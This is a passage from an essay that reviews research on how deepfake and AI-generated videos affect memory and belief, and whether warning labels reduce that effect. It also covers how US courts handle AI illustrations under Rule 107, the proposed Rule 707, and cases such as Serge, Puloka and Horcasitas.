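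The researchers then told participants that some of the films might be fake and asked them to rate each from 0 (definitely not real) to 100 (definitely real). Invented films scored 29 with a deepfake clip and 30 without, while genuine remakes scored 71 with a genuine clip and 62 without. After the warning, deepfake clips made invented films no more believable, although genuine clips still made genuine remakes more believable. The researchers did not ask the memory questions again, so these results cover only belief.

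### Pictures compared with words

The two experiments made different comparisons, so their results need not conflict. In the film study, everyone read the false claim and some people also saw a clip that repeated it, so the clip could add only vividness. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, the altered picture was the only source of the false detail, and the control group received no false information. The experiment therefore compared a false picture with the truth, not with a false sentence. A false picture could double the error rate in that comparison and still mislead people no more than a false sentence would.

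None of the four groups in the MIT experiment read a sentence such as "a military vehicle stood in the street" instead of seeing the edited picture, so the experiment could not directly compare the effects of pictures and text. Ching and colleagues found that many deepfake experiments also lack such a group. Their review, which shares several authors with the film study, covered work up to April 2024 and narrowed 2,004 papers to 22 relevant ones. They judged the evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive inconclusive.

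Words alone can distort memory. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave higher speed estimates when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "hit". Those who were asked about cars that "smashed" were also more likely to report broken glass, although there was none. How much the words convey seems to matter. The balloon text described the event and worked better than a photograph, but hearing only that a video exists gives people much less to imagine. In a 2010 experiment described by Murphy and colleagues, people who saw a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as people who only heard that such a video existed.

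The kind of detail probably matters as well. A single sentence can fully convey the idea of Will Smith starring in *The Matrix*, but few witnesses would describe a face, the light and a position in the road as fully as a video shows them. An animation that repeats what an expert has said aloud, as in the pizza van trial, resembles the film study, while one that adds a lowered gaze nobody has mentioned resembles the MIT experiment. A court would normally stop the engineer from testifying, without any basis, that the driver was looking down. The video can show the jury the same thing without anyone saying it, so it is little comfort that words would be equally powerful.

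### The driver's memory

The MIT participants had seen the original photographs, so they were in a position like that of witnesses. Jurors never saw the collision, so an illustration can distort only their understanding of the event and their memory of the evidence. The driver is more vulnerable to false memories of the collision because they were there and remember almost nothing.

Murphy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who watched a doctored video of themselves cheating at a task became more likely to believe that they had cheated. If an investigator showed the driver a generated reconstruction before taking a statement, the driver might later sincerely testify to having looked down. The jury would then hear the invented detail as testimony, which counts as proof, and an instruction to treat the video as an illustration would come too late.

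## Videos that viewers were told were fake

A warning before a video should work better than an instruction afterwards, because viewers can discount the content as they watch. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing, told some of them beforehand that it was fake, and then asked whether the person was guilty. They preregistered all three experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

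### A bribe and a burger

The first two experiments used a one-minute clip of John Carter, a fictional local government official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar. Holding a glass of wine, he tells an unseen companion "yeah I took the money" and adds that the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey, according to the transcript accompanying Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper. An actor performed the scene, and the researchers made the deepfake by replacing his face with another actor's.

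In a control version, the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. People who saw it learned nothing about a bribe, so their answers provide a baseline. Earlier experiments on deepfake warnings had only compared people who saw a fake with a warning to people who saw it without one. That comparison can show that a warning reduces the fake's influence, but not whether any influence remains.

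The third experiment used a two-minute apology by Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer who admits that someone saw her eating a burger. Software generated a deepfake of the apology after training on a single three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. For comparison, the actor also performed the apology herself.

Viewers given the specific warning read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The generic warning, used only in the second experiment, was "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". A short definition of deepfakes followed each warning. After the clip, participants rated the person's guilt from -3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was labelled "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

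### How much the warning removed

In the first experiment, 75 Americans watched the deepfake after the specific warning and 100 watched the control version. The average guilt rating was 0.87 in the warned group and -0.40 in the control group. Warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office. But nobody saw the deepfake without a warning, so the experiment could not show how much difference the warning made.

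The second experiment filled that gap. It divided 275 Americans into seven groups of 34 to 48.

| Video and warning | Guilt rating | Rating of whether the video was a deepfake | Called Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
| Genuine, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
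| Genuine, generic warning | 1.49 | -0.18 | 82.1% |
| Genuine, specific warning | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |
| Control | -0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points, from -0.29 to 2.14. The specific warning lowered the rating to 0.62, removing about 63% of the effect. Because the groups were small, the remaining 0.91-point effect has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. Between a tenth and two thirds of the original effect may therefore have remained after the warning.

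The written answers suggest that the average of 0.62 reflects a split among viewers rather than a slight lean towards guilt by everyone. Of the 34 people who saw the deepfake after the specific warning, 16 called Carter guilty and cited something in the video as a reason. A jury of twelve would probably include some people who set the video aside and some who did not.

People who read the generic warning were no more likely than unwarned people to think the clip was a deepfake, yet it lowered their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine video, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky suspect that it made people distrust video in general, so they advise against such warnings. A judge who warned jurors about AI without identifying a particular exhibit might have the same effect.

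The influencer's confession, shown to 223 people in Britain, produced a similar pattern. Viewers who saw the genuine video without a warning gave an average rating of 2.00, while those who saw the deepfake with a warning gave 1.04. The share who believed the deepfake confession because of the video fell from 87.5% without a warning to 56% with one. This experiment had no control video, so Clark and Lewandowsky compared the warned group with the midpoint of the scale, a weaker baseline.

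### Viewers who accepted the warning

Clark and Lewandowsky checked whether warned viewers blamed Carter because they didn't believe the warning, by looking separately at those who said that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said so. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as the whole group's, and 28 of them relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. The corresponding group's average was 0.43 in the second experiment and 0.67 in the third. About half of the people in these groups still relied on the video.

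This is the most striking result in the paper, but the group counted as recognising the fake seems to include anyone who answered "maybe yes" or higher, and so some people who were far from sure. In the second experiment it also includes people who had read only the generic warning, which was not about this clip. People in this group may also differ from the control group in other ways, since the researchers did not assign them to it at random.

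The researchers also excluded participants who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, which he reveals in the last few seconds of the video. People who took the warning seriously might well have stopped listening by then. Excluding them would make warnings look less effective than they are, although jurors are less free to stop listening.

Participants' reasons for thinking the video fake suggest that many relied more on what they saw than on the warning. Of the 30 warned viewers in the third experiment who thought the influencer's video was a deepfake, 24 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky note that the warning appeared to come from a social media platform, and suggest testing whether people would trust other sources more. A warning from a judge or the video's creator would presumably leave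 less room for doubt.

### Genuine videos flagged as fake

Some participants received the specific warning before a genuine video. For Carter, this false warning lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, though two thirds of the group still called him guilty because of the video. Clark and Lewandowsky connect the result to the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing a real recording as a deepfake. For the influencer, the false warning did not significantly change whether participants judged the influencer guilty or the video fake.

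Hameleers and Marquart (2023) falsely told viewers that an authentic political video was misinformation or disinformation. This made viewers find the video less credible, and the effect lasted three days, but their policy preferences did not change.

The false warnings may also indicate how well accurate warnings will work as deepfakes improve. Genuine footage has no visual defects that would reveal a fake, so watching it after a false warning is much like watching a flawless deepfake after an accurate one. For Carter, the specific warning removed 0.89 of the 2.47 points that the genuine video had added, or a little over a third, compared with five eighths for the face swap. The experiment was too small to establish that difference reliably, but it is what one would expect if viewers of the deepfake relied partly on visible flaws. A photorealistic reconstruction might have few such flaws.

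### A fictional official in a fictional deepfake

John Carter is fictional, so participants had to imagine a world in which he exists and, within that world, a video that might be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky call this structure "nested fiction" and say they cannot rule it out as a partial explanation of their results. Participants may have answered a question about the story, in which a man confesses to taking a bribe, without forming any false belief about the evidence, just as a film audience will call the villain guilty while knowing that an actor only pretended to commit the crimes.

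Clark and Lewandowsky reply that participants' written explanations dealt with the evidence inside the scenario, and that none suggested confusion about the fiction. This seems only partly convincing. One explanation for a guilty rating was "He admitted that he took the money", which could have been written by someone misled by the video or by someone merely following the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky themselves recommend that future studies measure how participants understand the fictional scenario.

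The fact that Carter is fictional cannot alone explain why a warning lowered the ratings, because all the participants who watched him were judging a fictional man. But it could explain why the ratings did not fall all the way to the control group's level, and the case against relying on warnings depends on that result.

In the first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also asked a question close to the one a court would want answered: "Do you think the video shows what actually happened?" Participants interpreted it in so many ways that the researchers set the answers aside. Some commented on the sounds covering the words, and others pointed out that the video showed a man describing an event, not the event itself. Anyone who tests labelled reconstructions will need to ask about particular details instead.

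### Discrediting the witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran a much larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). Each of its two experiments had 1,250 British participants, who read a 399-word briefing about a fictional hit-and-run in which the driver of a white car seriously injured a woman. The briefing included a statement by a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the state of the roads and was not a suspect.

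A control group read only the briefing. Everyone else read it and then watched a deepfake of just under a minute in which a woman on a podcast says she saw Whittaker at the wheel. Half of these viewers first read a warning that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false". Earlier research had found that corrections work better when people also have a reason to distrust the source, so the team tried to make the woman less credible to see if this made the warning more effective.

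The first experiment varied her accent. British participants who heard an Indian accent rather than a British one gave slightly higher guilt ratings and thought the video was more reliable and less likely to be fake. The team had expected them to find the Indian accent less credible, as studies of accent bias suggest. The warning worked about equally well with both accents.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners noticed flaws in an artificial voice more easily when its accent was familiar. Among unwarned participants, those who more strongly suspected the video was fake tended to give lower guilt ratings when the voice was British (a correlation of -0.24), but the correlation was not significant when it was Indian (-0.10). With roughly 250 people in each group, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, so the explanation remains speculative.

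In the second experiment, everyone heard the British accent after a voiceover introduced the woman. One version presented her as a doctor and respected member of the community, and the other as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered the guilt ratings, and so did the warning, but the warning had less effect when she had already been discredited.

A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the warning alone removed about a third of the video's effect on guilt ratings, and discrediting the witness alone removed about two fifths. Together they removed only about half, rather than the roughly 70% expected if their effects had simply added up. The most likely reason is that both discourage viewers from relying on the witness, so the second adds little for someone already persuaded by the first.

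The test statistics imply that the woman's reputation still mattered about half as much to warned viewers as to unwarned ones. It should not have mattered to a viewer who fully accepted the warning, because if the video is a deepfake, neither a doctor nor a fraudster said those words. Either many warned viewers doubted the warning, or they still treated a computer-made figure as a person giving evidence. Doubt would have been understandable, because "likely to be false" leaves open the possibility that the accusation is true.

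Spearing and colleagues offer another explanation, based on research into continued influence. The briefing never identifies the driver, so viewers who dismiss the accusation don't know who was driving, and Whittaker is the only candidate they have been given.

These experiments are better evidence than the originals about the size of the effect, because the groups were about six times as large and participants had more of a case to consider. By the same rough calculation, the warning removed about two fifths of the video's effect in the accent experiment. The earlier figure of five eighths may therefore have been high by chance because the sample was small, although the videos, the wording and the baselines also differed. The larger experiments do not resolve the doubt about nested fiction, because Whittaker, like Carter, is fictional.

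### Two real politicians

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using deepfakes of real people. Petrova (2026) describes the study for the news site PsyPost in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in three surveys over a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political address and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

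Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine addresses, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. The fall was largest among each politician's supporters, partly because opponents' ratings were already low. Viewers' wider political views did not change. Americans who saw the Pelosi video, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Seeing the video twice lowered American participants' opinions of Pelosi further but did not make the video more believable.

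The researchers also tested two countermeasures. General advice on spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no effect. A fact-check right after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not restore the politician's reputation. Most of the damage to it had faded by the end of the week.

Ching and colleagues' review of deepfake research describes an earlier experiment in which a deepfake also harmed a politician's image, even though viewers did not find it credible. Nested fiction cannot explain these results, because Pelosi and Buma are real people and viewers already had opinions about them. It seems people can reject a video as evidence and still think less of the person in it.

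Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake material that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing, but text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

The two studies may have reached different results because they used different kinds of fact-check. According to Petrova, the corrections in the study of Pelosi and Buma refuted the statements in the videos point by point. Showing that a speech is full of errors doesn't clear the person who seemed to give it, whereas learning that a scandal never happened removes the reason to think badly of the politician. If this is right, a correction should say plainly what the person did not do. But the studies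 also differed in their politicians, scandals and measures, and no experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of fact-check directly.

The memory experiments were inconclusive on whether pictures do more harm than words. In Dan's study, the fake videos did substantial damage and the text fakes did not. Soto-Sanfiel and Fu's *Deepfaking the Past* found the reverse with videos that "resurrected" historical figures. Viewers remembered the videos less accurately than an equivalent written account and thought them less truthful. A video of a long-dead person speaking is obviously artificial, which may not be true of a clip of a politician in a scandal.

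### From a fake confession to an open reconstruction

A generated video of the collision should be less harmful than these deepfakes. Its maker would say from the start that it was an illustration, so jurors would have no reason to doubt the warning. It would not contain a confession, which is one of the strongest kinds of evidence. The viewers who judged Carter knew only what the clip showed, while jurors would also hear from the engineer and the other side and see the police photographs.

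Other differences make a reconstruction harder to discount. A viewer who accepted the warning about Carter could get the right answer by ignoring the clip. Jurors still have to use the collision video because its skid mark and point of impact are accurate. Distrust can also spread beyond the subject of a warning, as it did with labelled images online. In the second podcast experiment, warned viewers also found the voiceover less reliable, although the warning was about the woman's video.

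The usual label for an illustration is also weaker than the warnings in these experiments. Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning implied that the confession never happened, while "AI-generated" means only that AI made the video. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Of the participants told that an AI model or a human expert wrote the message, 92% believed the label, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

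That response may be quite reasonable, since being written by a machine doesn't make an argument worse. Jurors could reason the same way about a reconstruction. If they assume that the engineer checked the video, knowing that AI drew it gives them no reason to doubt where it shows the driver looking.

The study of Pelosi and Buma suggests that a video might still influence jurors even if a judge told them which details were invented. If the video showed the driver looking at a phone, jurors might sincerely say that they don't believe that detail and still come away thinking of the driver as careless. Asking them whether they believed the video would not reveal this.

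The damage fades within a week, but this is less reassuring in court than in politics. A voter who watches a deepfake a month before an election has time to recover from it, but a lawyer can replay a reconstruction in the closing argument, just before the jury retires. The verdict then stands after the impression that influenced it has faded.

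## Federal Rule of Evidence 107 and the courts' tests for animations

A lawyer who wants to replay a reconstruction during closing argument needs the trial judge's permission. US federal judges have decided such requests under Federal Rule of Evidence 107 since it took effect on 1 December 2024. Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) describe it in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* as the first federal rule to set standards for illustrative aids.

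US courts treat a picture as an illustrative aid or as substantive evidence depending on what a party wants the jury to do with it. The collision video is an illustrative aid if the engineer plays it to help jurors follow her account of the skid. But if the lawyer for the pedestrian's family tells jurors to watch it to see how fast the car was going, the lawyer is using it as proof, and it has to pass the much stricter tests for substantive evidence, even if the first frame is labelled "illustration".

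### What Rule 107 requires

Under Rule 107(a), a judge may allow an illustrative aid unless the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion of the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay or wasted time substantially outweighs its "utility in assisting comprehension". Rule 403, which covers evidence in general, has a similar list but weighs the dangers against probative value, the power to make a disputed fact more or less likely. An illustrative aid has no probative value of its own, so the judge considers how much it helps jurors understand. The word "substantially" favours the party offering the aid, because the jury sees it even if the help and the danger are about equal.

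The aid may help jurors understand either evidence or argument, and Trial Magazine notes that the rule therefore covers opening statements and closing arguments. The other side can question a witness who presents a video, but when a lawyer shows one in a closing argument, there is no witness to question.

Rule 107(b) provides that an illustrative aid is not evidence and keeps it out of the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. Jurors therefore can't replay a vivid clip while they deliberate, but they also can't check their memory against it. A juror who remembers the driver glancing down, but not whether that came from a witness or the video, can find out only by asking the judge.

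Part (c) requires the parties to put the aid in the record when practicable, so that an appeals court can see what the jurors saw. A video file is easy to keep, unlike a whiteboard sketch, which may be erased the same day. But a generated video's file does not include the prompt or the rejected versions, so the appeals judges could see the driver looking down without knowing whether the lawyer had asked for that. Under part (d), a separate rule governs charts that prove the contents of voluminous records, because those charts are evidence.

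The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the federal evidence rules, modelled Rule 107 on a rule from Maine. The committee's published draft also required lawyers to give notice before using an aid, unless they had good cause not to. According to minutes from U.S. Courts, the committee dropped this requirement because lawyers make some aids on the spot, and because notice of the aids for an opening or closing would expose attorney work product, the confidential preparation for a case. Judges can still order notice, although the committee warns in its note to the rule that early disclosure "may improperly preview witness examination or attorney argument".

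The text of Rule 107 also does not require a limiting instruction. A party can demand one under Rule 105, but that rule is about evidence, so it fits illustrative aids awkwardly. Judges can give the instruction anyway, though in practice much depends on whether a lawyer asks. Some don't, for fear of drawing attention to what they want jurors to forget. Experiments with mock jurors also give them some reason to doubt that an instruction would work.

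### Two state decisions on animations

State courts had developed tests for animations well before Rule 107. In 2001 Michael Serge, a former police officer in Pennsylvania, shot and killed his wife. He said she had attacked him with a knife. Prosecutors argued that he had placed the knife near her body afterwards. They showed jurors a computer animation of their experts' account, in which he shot her in the back and then through the heart as she knelt. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder.

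In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the use of the prosecution's animation of a shooting. The court required an animation to be a fair and accurate representation of the evidence it portrays, to be relevant, and to have probative value that is not outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice. Rule 107's text has no separate accuracy requirement, although a federal judge can treat an inaccurate aid as misleading. The trial judge in *Serge* had also instructed the jurors that the animation illustrated the prosecution experts' opinion and was not a definitive re-creation of the shooting.

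One of the Pennsylvania court's main reasons for approving the animation was that it had no sound, facial expressions, lifelike movement or blood. A typical AI-generated version of the same scene would have faces and lifelike movement, so that reason would not apply to it.

The prosecution's animation cost between $10,000 and $20,000, and Serge also argued that he could not afford one of his own. Generative AI has the advantage of making this objection much weaker, because a poor defendant can now show the jury his version too.

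In *People v. Duenas* (2012), a case about the murder of a Los Angeles County deputy sheriff, the California Supreme Court upheld prosecutors' use of an animation to illustrate their experts' account of the shooting. An animation is admissible in California if it fairly and accurately represents the evidence to which it relates. The court set a stricter test for simulations. If a simulation uses a new scientific technique, the party offering it must first show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique.

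Federal courts apply Rule 702 when an expert relies on a simulation. The party offering the testimony has to show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert applied reliably. The engineer's skid formula would easily count as a reliable principle. A simulation that used it to put the car at exactly 42 km/h would fail the requirement of sufficient facts, because nobody knows whether the road was wet. An animation at 42 km/h would not have to meet that test. But the engineer can testify only to a range of speeds, so an animation showing a single speed may not match her testimony, and the other side could object under *Serge* or *Duenas* that it is not a fair representation.

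### AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

In 2024, a Washington court had to decide whether AI-enhanced video could serve as proof, and excluded it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the original phone video of a 2021 shooting was already in evidence, and the defence's expert argued that the original had low resolution, motion blur and fuzzy images.

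Washington uses the *Frye* test, which, like California's test for new techniques, requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a method. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that film-makers widely used the Topaz Labs software, but that the judge chose forensic video analysts as the relevant community, and they had not accepted it. That choice seems right, since film-makers mainly want a picture that looks good. Resch adds that most consumer enhancement tools have never been validated for forensic use.

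The judge also reasoned that the video would cause "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" and perhaps a "time-consuming trial within a trial" over the AI's methods (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024). Rule 107 lists confusion and delay as dangers, so a federal lawyer who offered such a clip only as an illustration would face the same concerns. A sharpened clip is a poor illustration because it looks like the evidence it is supposed to explain. An expert who wants to show what he thinks a blurred figure is doing could draw an outline on the original frame. The decision comes from a trial court, however, and does not bind other judges.

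### An AI-made diagram in *Edwards v. Grubbs*

In March 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, included an AI-generated diagram in an opinion, which *Example of a Proper Use of GenAI* (Berman, 2026) describes. An Atlanta police officer had fired a taser at Jerry Blasingame, who was running away and fell down a steep embankment onto the concrete base of a utility box. A jury awarded damages, and the court upheld the verdict but reduced the punitive damages. The diagram shows the slope with the caption "Illustrative Diagram: 23ft 9 in Fall at 30-40° Decline", and a footnote discloses that generative AI produced it.

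It is unclear who made the diagram. Berman treats it as an exhibit from the trial record, but the judge who dissented in part cited the same page of the record as a photograph, so the court may have made the diagram itself. If a party showed it at trial, the other side could have objected. Rule 107 covers only aids that a party presents, and no one has a chance to object to a picture that judges add to their opinion.

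The word "Fall" in the caption fits the majority's description of the descent better than the partial dissent's, and a footnote about AI does not alert readers to that. An earlier case, *Bradley*, had held it obviously unconstitutional to tase an unarmed, non-dangerous man on top of an eight-foot wall. The majority found the embankment similar, referring to "a drop of about 24 feet". The partial dissent objected that Blasingame had tumbled that distance downhill, not dropped it. If the 23 feet 9 inches ran entirely along a slope of 30 to 40 degrees, the vertical descent was about 12 to 15 feet, which is more than the wall in *Bradley* but well short of 24 feet. The real figure may be lower, because the partial dissent also mentions a short upward stretch before the descent.

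Berman thinks the AI image mattered to the outcome, but the passages he quotes don't establish this, because they rely on the slope's length and angle, which the court also gave in words. The diagram repeated those measurements without adding a face or a motive, so it was about as safe as an AI illustration can be.

### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee has spent three years considering whether AI needs its own evidence rules. Its main proposal, Rule 707, covers AI output that a party offers without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions the committee's example, an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Rule 702 would apply if a doctor gave that opinion in court, but it might not if a clerk just printed out the report. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to the printout.

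The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, counted 59 written comments. Of these, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected that "machine-generated evidence", the term in the published draft, covered too much. The committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead, require notice to the other side, and require an expert to explain the system except in exceptional circumstances. In May 2026 it decided not to publish this version for comment and to consult experts first.

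Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October in Boston, where it planned to hear from technologists and trial lawyers, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The committee's parent body, the Standing Committee, meets on 5 January 2027.

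Even if Rule 707 took effect, it might not reach a labelled reconstruction, for several reasons:

- The draft applies to evidence, and under Rule 107 an illustrative aid is not evidence.
- It applies only when no expert presents the output. In the collision case the engineer would be on the witness stand.
- It applies only to output that would need an expert's backing if a witness said it. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A lawyer would argue that a video of the engineer's account contains no conclusion except hers.
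- The draft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which describes a program that estimates speeds better than one that draws streets.

The third reason can be challenged. If the generator made the driver look down, and neither the engineer nor the lawyer chose that detail, the video contains something very like a conclusion about the driver's attention that no witness vouches for.

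The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on deepfakes. If a party produced enough evidence that an item was an AI fabrication, the side offering it would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. This draft would not cover an honest reconstruction either. At the May meeting the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, explained that it would not apply to images that prosecutors concede are fabricated, because nobody is offering them as something they are not. Of the three rules, only Rule 107 is therefore likely to govern a labelled video.

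### Whether courts need new rules

Many lawyers think the existing rules are enough. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, argued that trial judges can already require parties to provide an expert if they want to present AI evidence, and that the problem of parties offering it without one had not yet arisen in court. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant. Deepfake disputes also seem rare so far. In a survey of federal trial judges, 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered one.

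Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, takes a middle position, arguing that American evidence rules are mostly "up to the task" but have a gap (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would close the gap by treating AI statements as hearsay, so that they fall under the rule that generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them. Illustrations would mostly be unaffected, since a party does not offer them to prove that what they depict is true.

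On the other side, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that her colleagues already see AI output in cases without an expert to explain it. Furman himself thought deepfakes differed from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and can have an outsized effect on a jury in audio or video form. Only the difficulty of detection depends on deception, so the other two concerns also apply to honest reconstructions.

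The existing test for illustrations seems adequate, but judges may lack the information they need to apply it. A judge can exclude a misleading video under Rule 107 only after learning what in it is invented, so the case for requiring advance notice is stronger than the case for a new admissibility test. The committee's objections to notice were reasonable for whiteboard sketches but are weaker for realistic videos of disputed events, which lawyers usually prepare before trial. A judge could require notice only for such videos. Notice would still reveal some of the lawyer's argument in advance, but federal civil procedure already accepts some of this by requiring retained experts to disclose exhibits that summarise or support their opinions.

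Full disclosure of prompts and drafts is harder to justify. The prompt would show which details the maker asked for, and the drafts would show whether the maker generated twenty clips and kept the most damning. The same prompt can also produce a driver looking down in one clip and ahead in the next, so the court can learn little from a single clip about how it was made. But civil procedure generally protects drafts of expert reports and much of what lawyers and experts say to each other, and lawyers would resist losing that protection. A less intrusive rule could require the witness who presents the video to sign a list of the visible details that rest on evidence, with everything else treated as invented. The list would not show whether the maker kept the most damning of twenty clips, but the judge and the other side could see whether the driver's gaze was based on evidence.

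Other countries are moving towards disclosure. A UK judge has instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, following a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). In Ontario, the Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

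A national standard in the United States would be difficult because states hold most trials and write their own evidence rules, though they often model them on the federal ones. Colorado's evidence committee did not propose adopting Rule 107, according to Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) minutes, while a Vermont Judiciary (2026) agenda lists a possible state version for discussion. The same collision video might therefore be subject to a "fair and accurate" test in a Pennsylvania state court and Rule 107's balancing test in a federal court nearby. Adding the accuracy requirement used in Pennsylvania and California to Rule 107 would narrow the difference without requiring anyone to define AI.

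### The collision video under Rule 107

Suppose the pedestrian's family sues the driver in federal court, and their lawyer wants to play a realistic generated video while the engineer testifies. The engineer can vouch for the skid mark, the point of impact and the speed range, but not for the video's invented details.

The video would help jurors in one respect, by showing how different 2.2 seconds and 3.1 seconds feel when someone has stepped into the road, which few people can judge unaided. The driver's face doesn't help with this, and it creates much of the risk. A lowered gaze could mislead jurors about whether the driver was careless, which is probably the main issue in the case. A frightened expression on the pedestrian's face also invites sympathy that has nothing to do with fault.

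In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges applying Rule 403 may discount the value of evidence when a less prejudicial alternative would prove the same point. Nothing in Rule 107 prevents the same reasoning. Here the alternative is a pair of plain clips, one at each end of the speed range, with grey figures and a view from above that leaves out the driver's head. They would show the timing just as well as the realistic video. A careful judge would probably refuse the realistic version and allow the clips, instructing the jury that the engineer's evidence doesn't favour either speed. The police photograph of the skid mark could go to the jury room as evidence, but the clips would normally stay out.

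Another judge could reasonably allow the realistic video with a general warning that it is only an illustration. An appeals court would be reluctant to reverse that choice, since it would review it only for abuse of discretion. The driver's lawyer would also have to object in time, which would be hard without notice, because the lawyer would first see the lowered gaze when the jurors did, and the whole approach lasts about three seconds.

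## The AI video of a dead victim at an Arizona sentencing

On 1 May 2025, at the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas for killing Christopher Pelkey, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey spoke to the court. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm of Phoenix, had no advance notice of the video, according to an ABC News story on WOKV, and did not object. The judge praised the video and imposed the longest term available to him for the killing. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing, as Bontke reported in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* (2026).

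The video in *State v. Horcasitas* showed a dead man saying words he had never said, rather than reconstructing the crime as the collision video would. It opened with a disclosure that AI had made it, so nobody in the courtroom could have mistaken it for a recording.

### The shooting and the right to make a statement

Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, and Horcasitas had both stopped at a red light on the afternoon of 13 November 2021. Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him, according to records cited in an Associated Press report carried by the Copper Courier. Horcasitas claimed self-defence, and Lamm argued that Pelkey had started the confrontation. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but a court vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. After a retrial in March 2025, a second jury convicted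 him of manslaughter. He also pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment.

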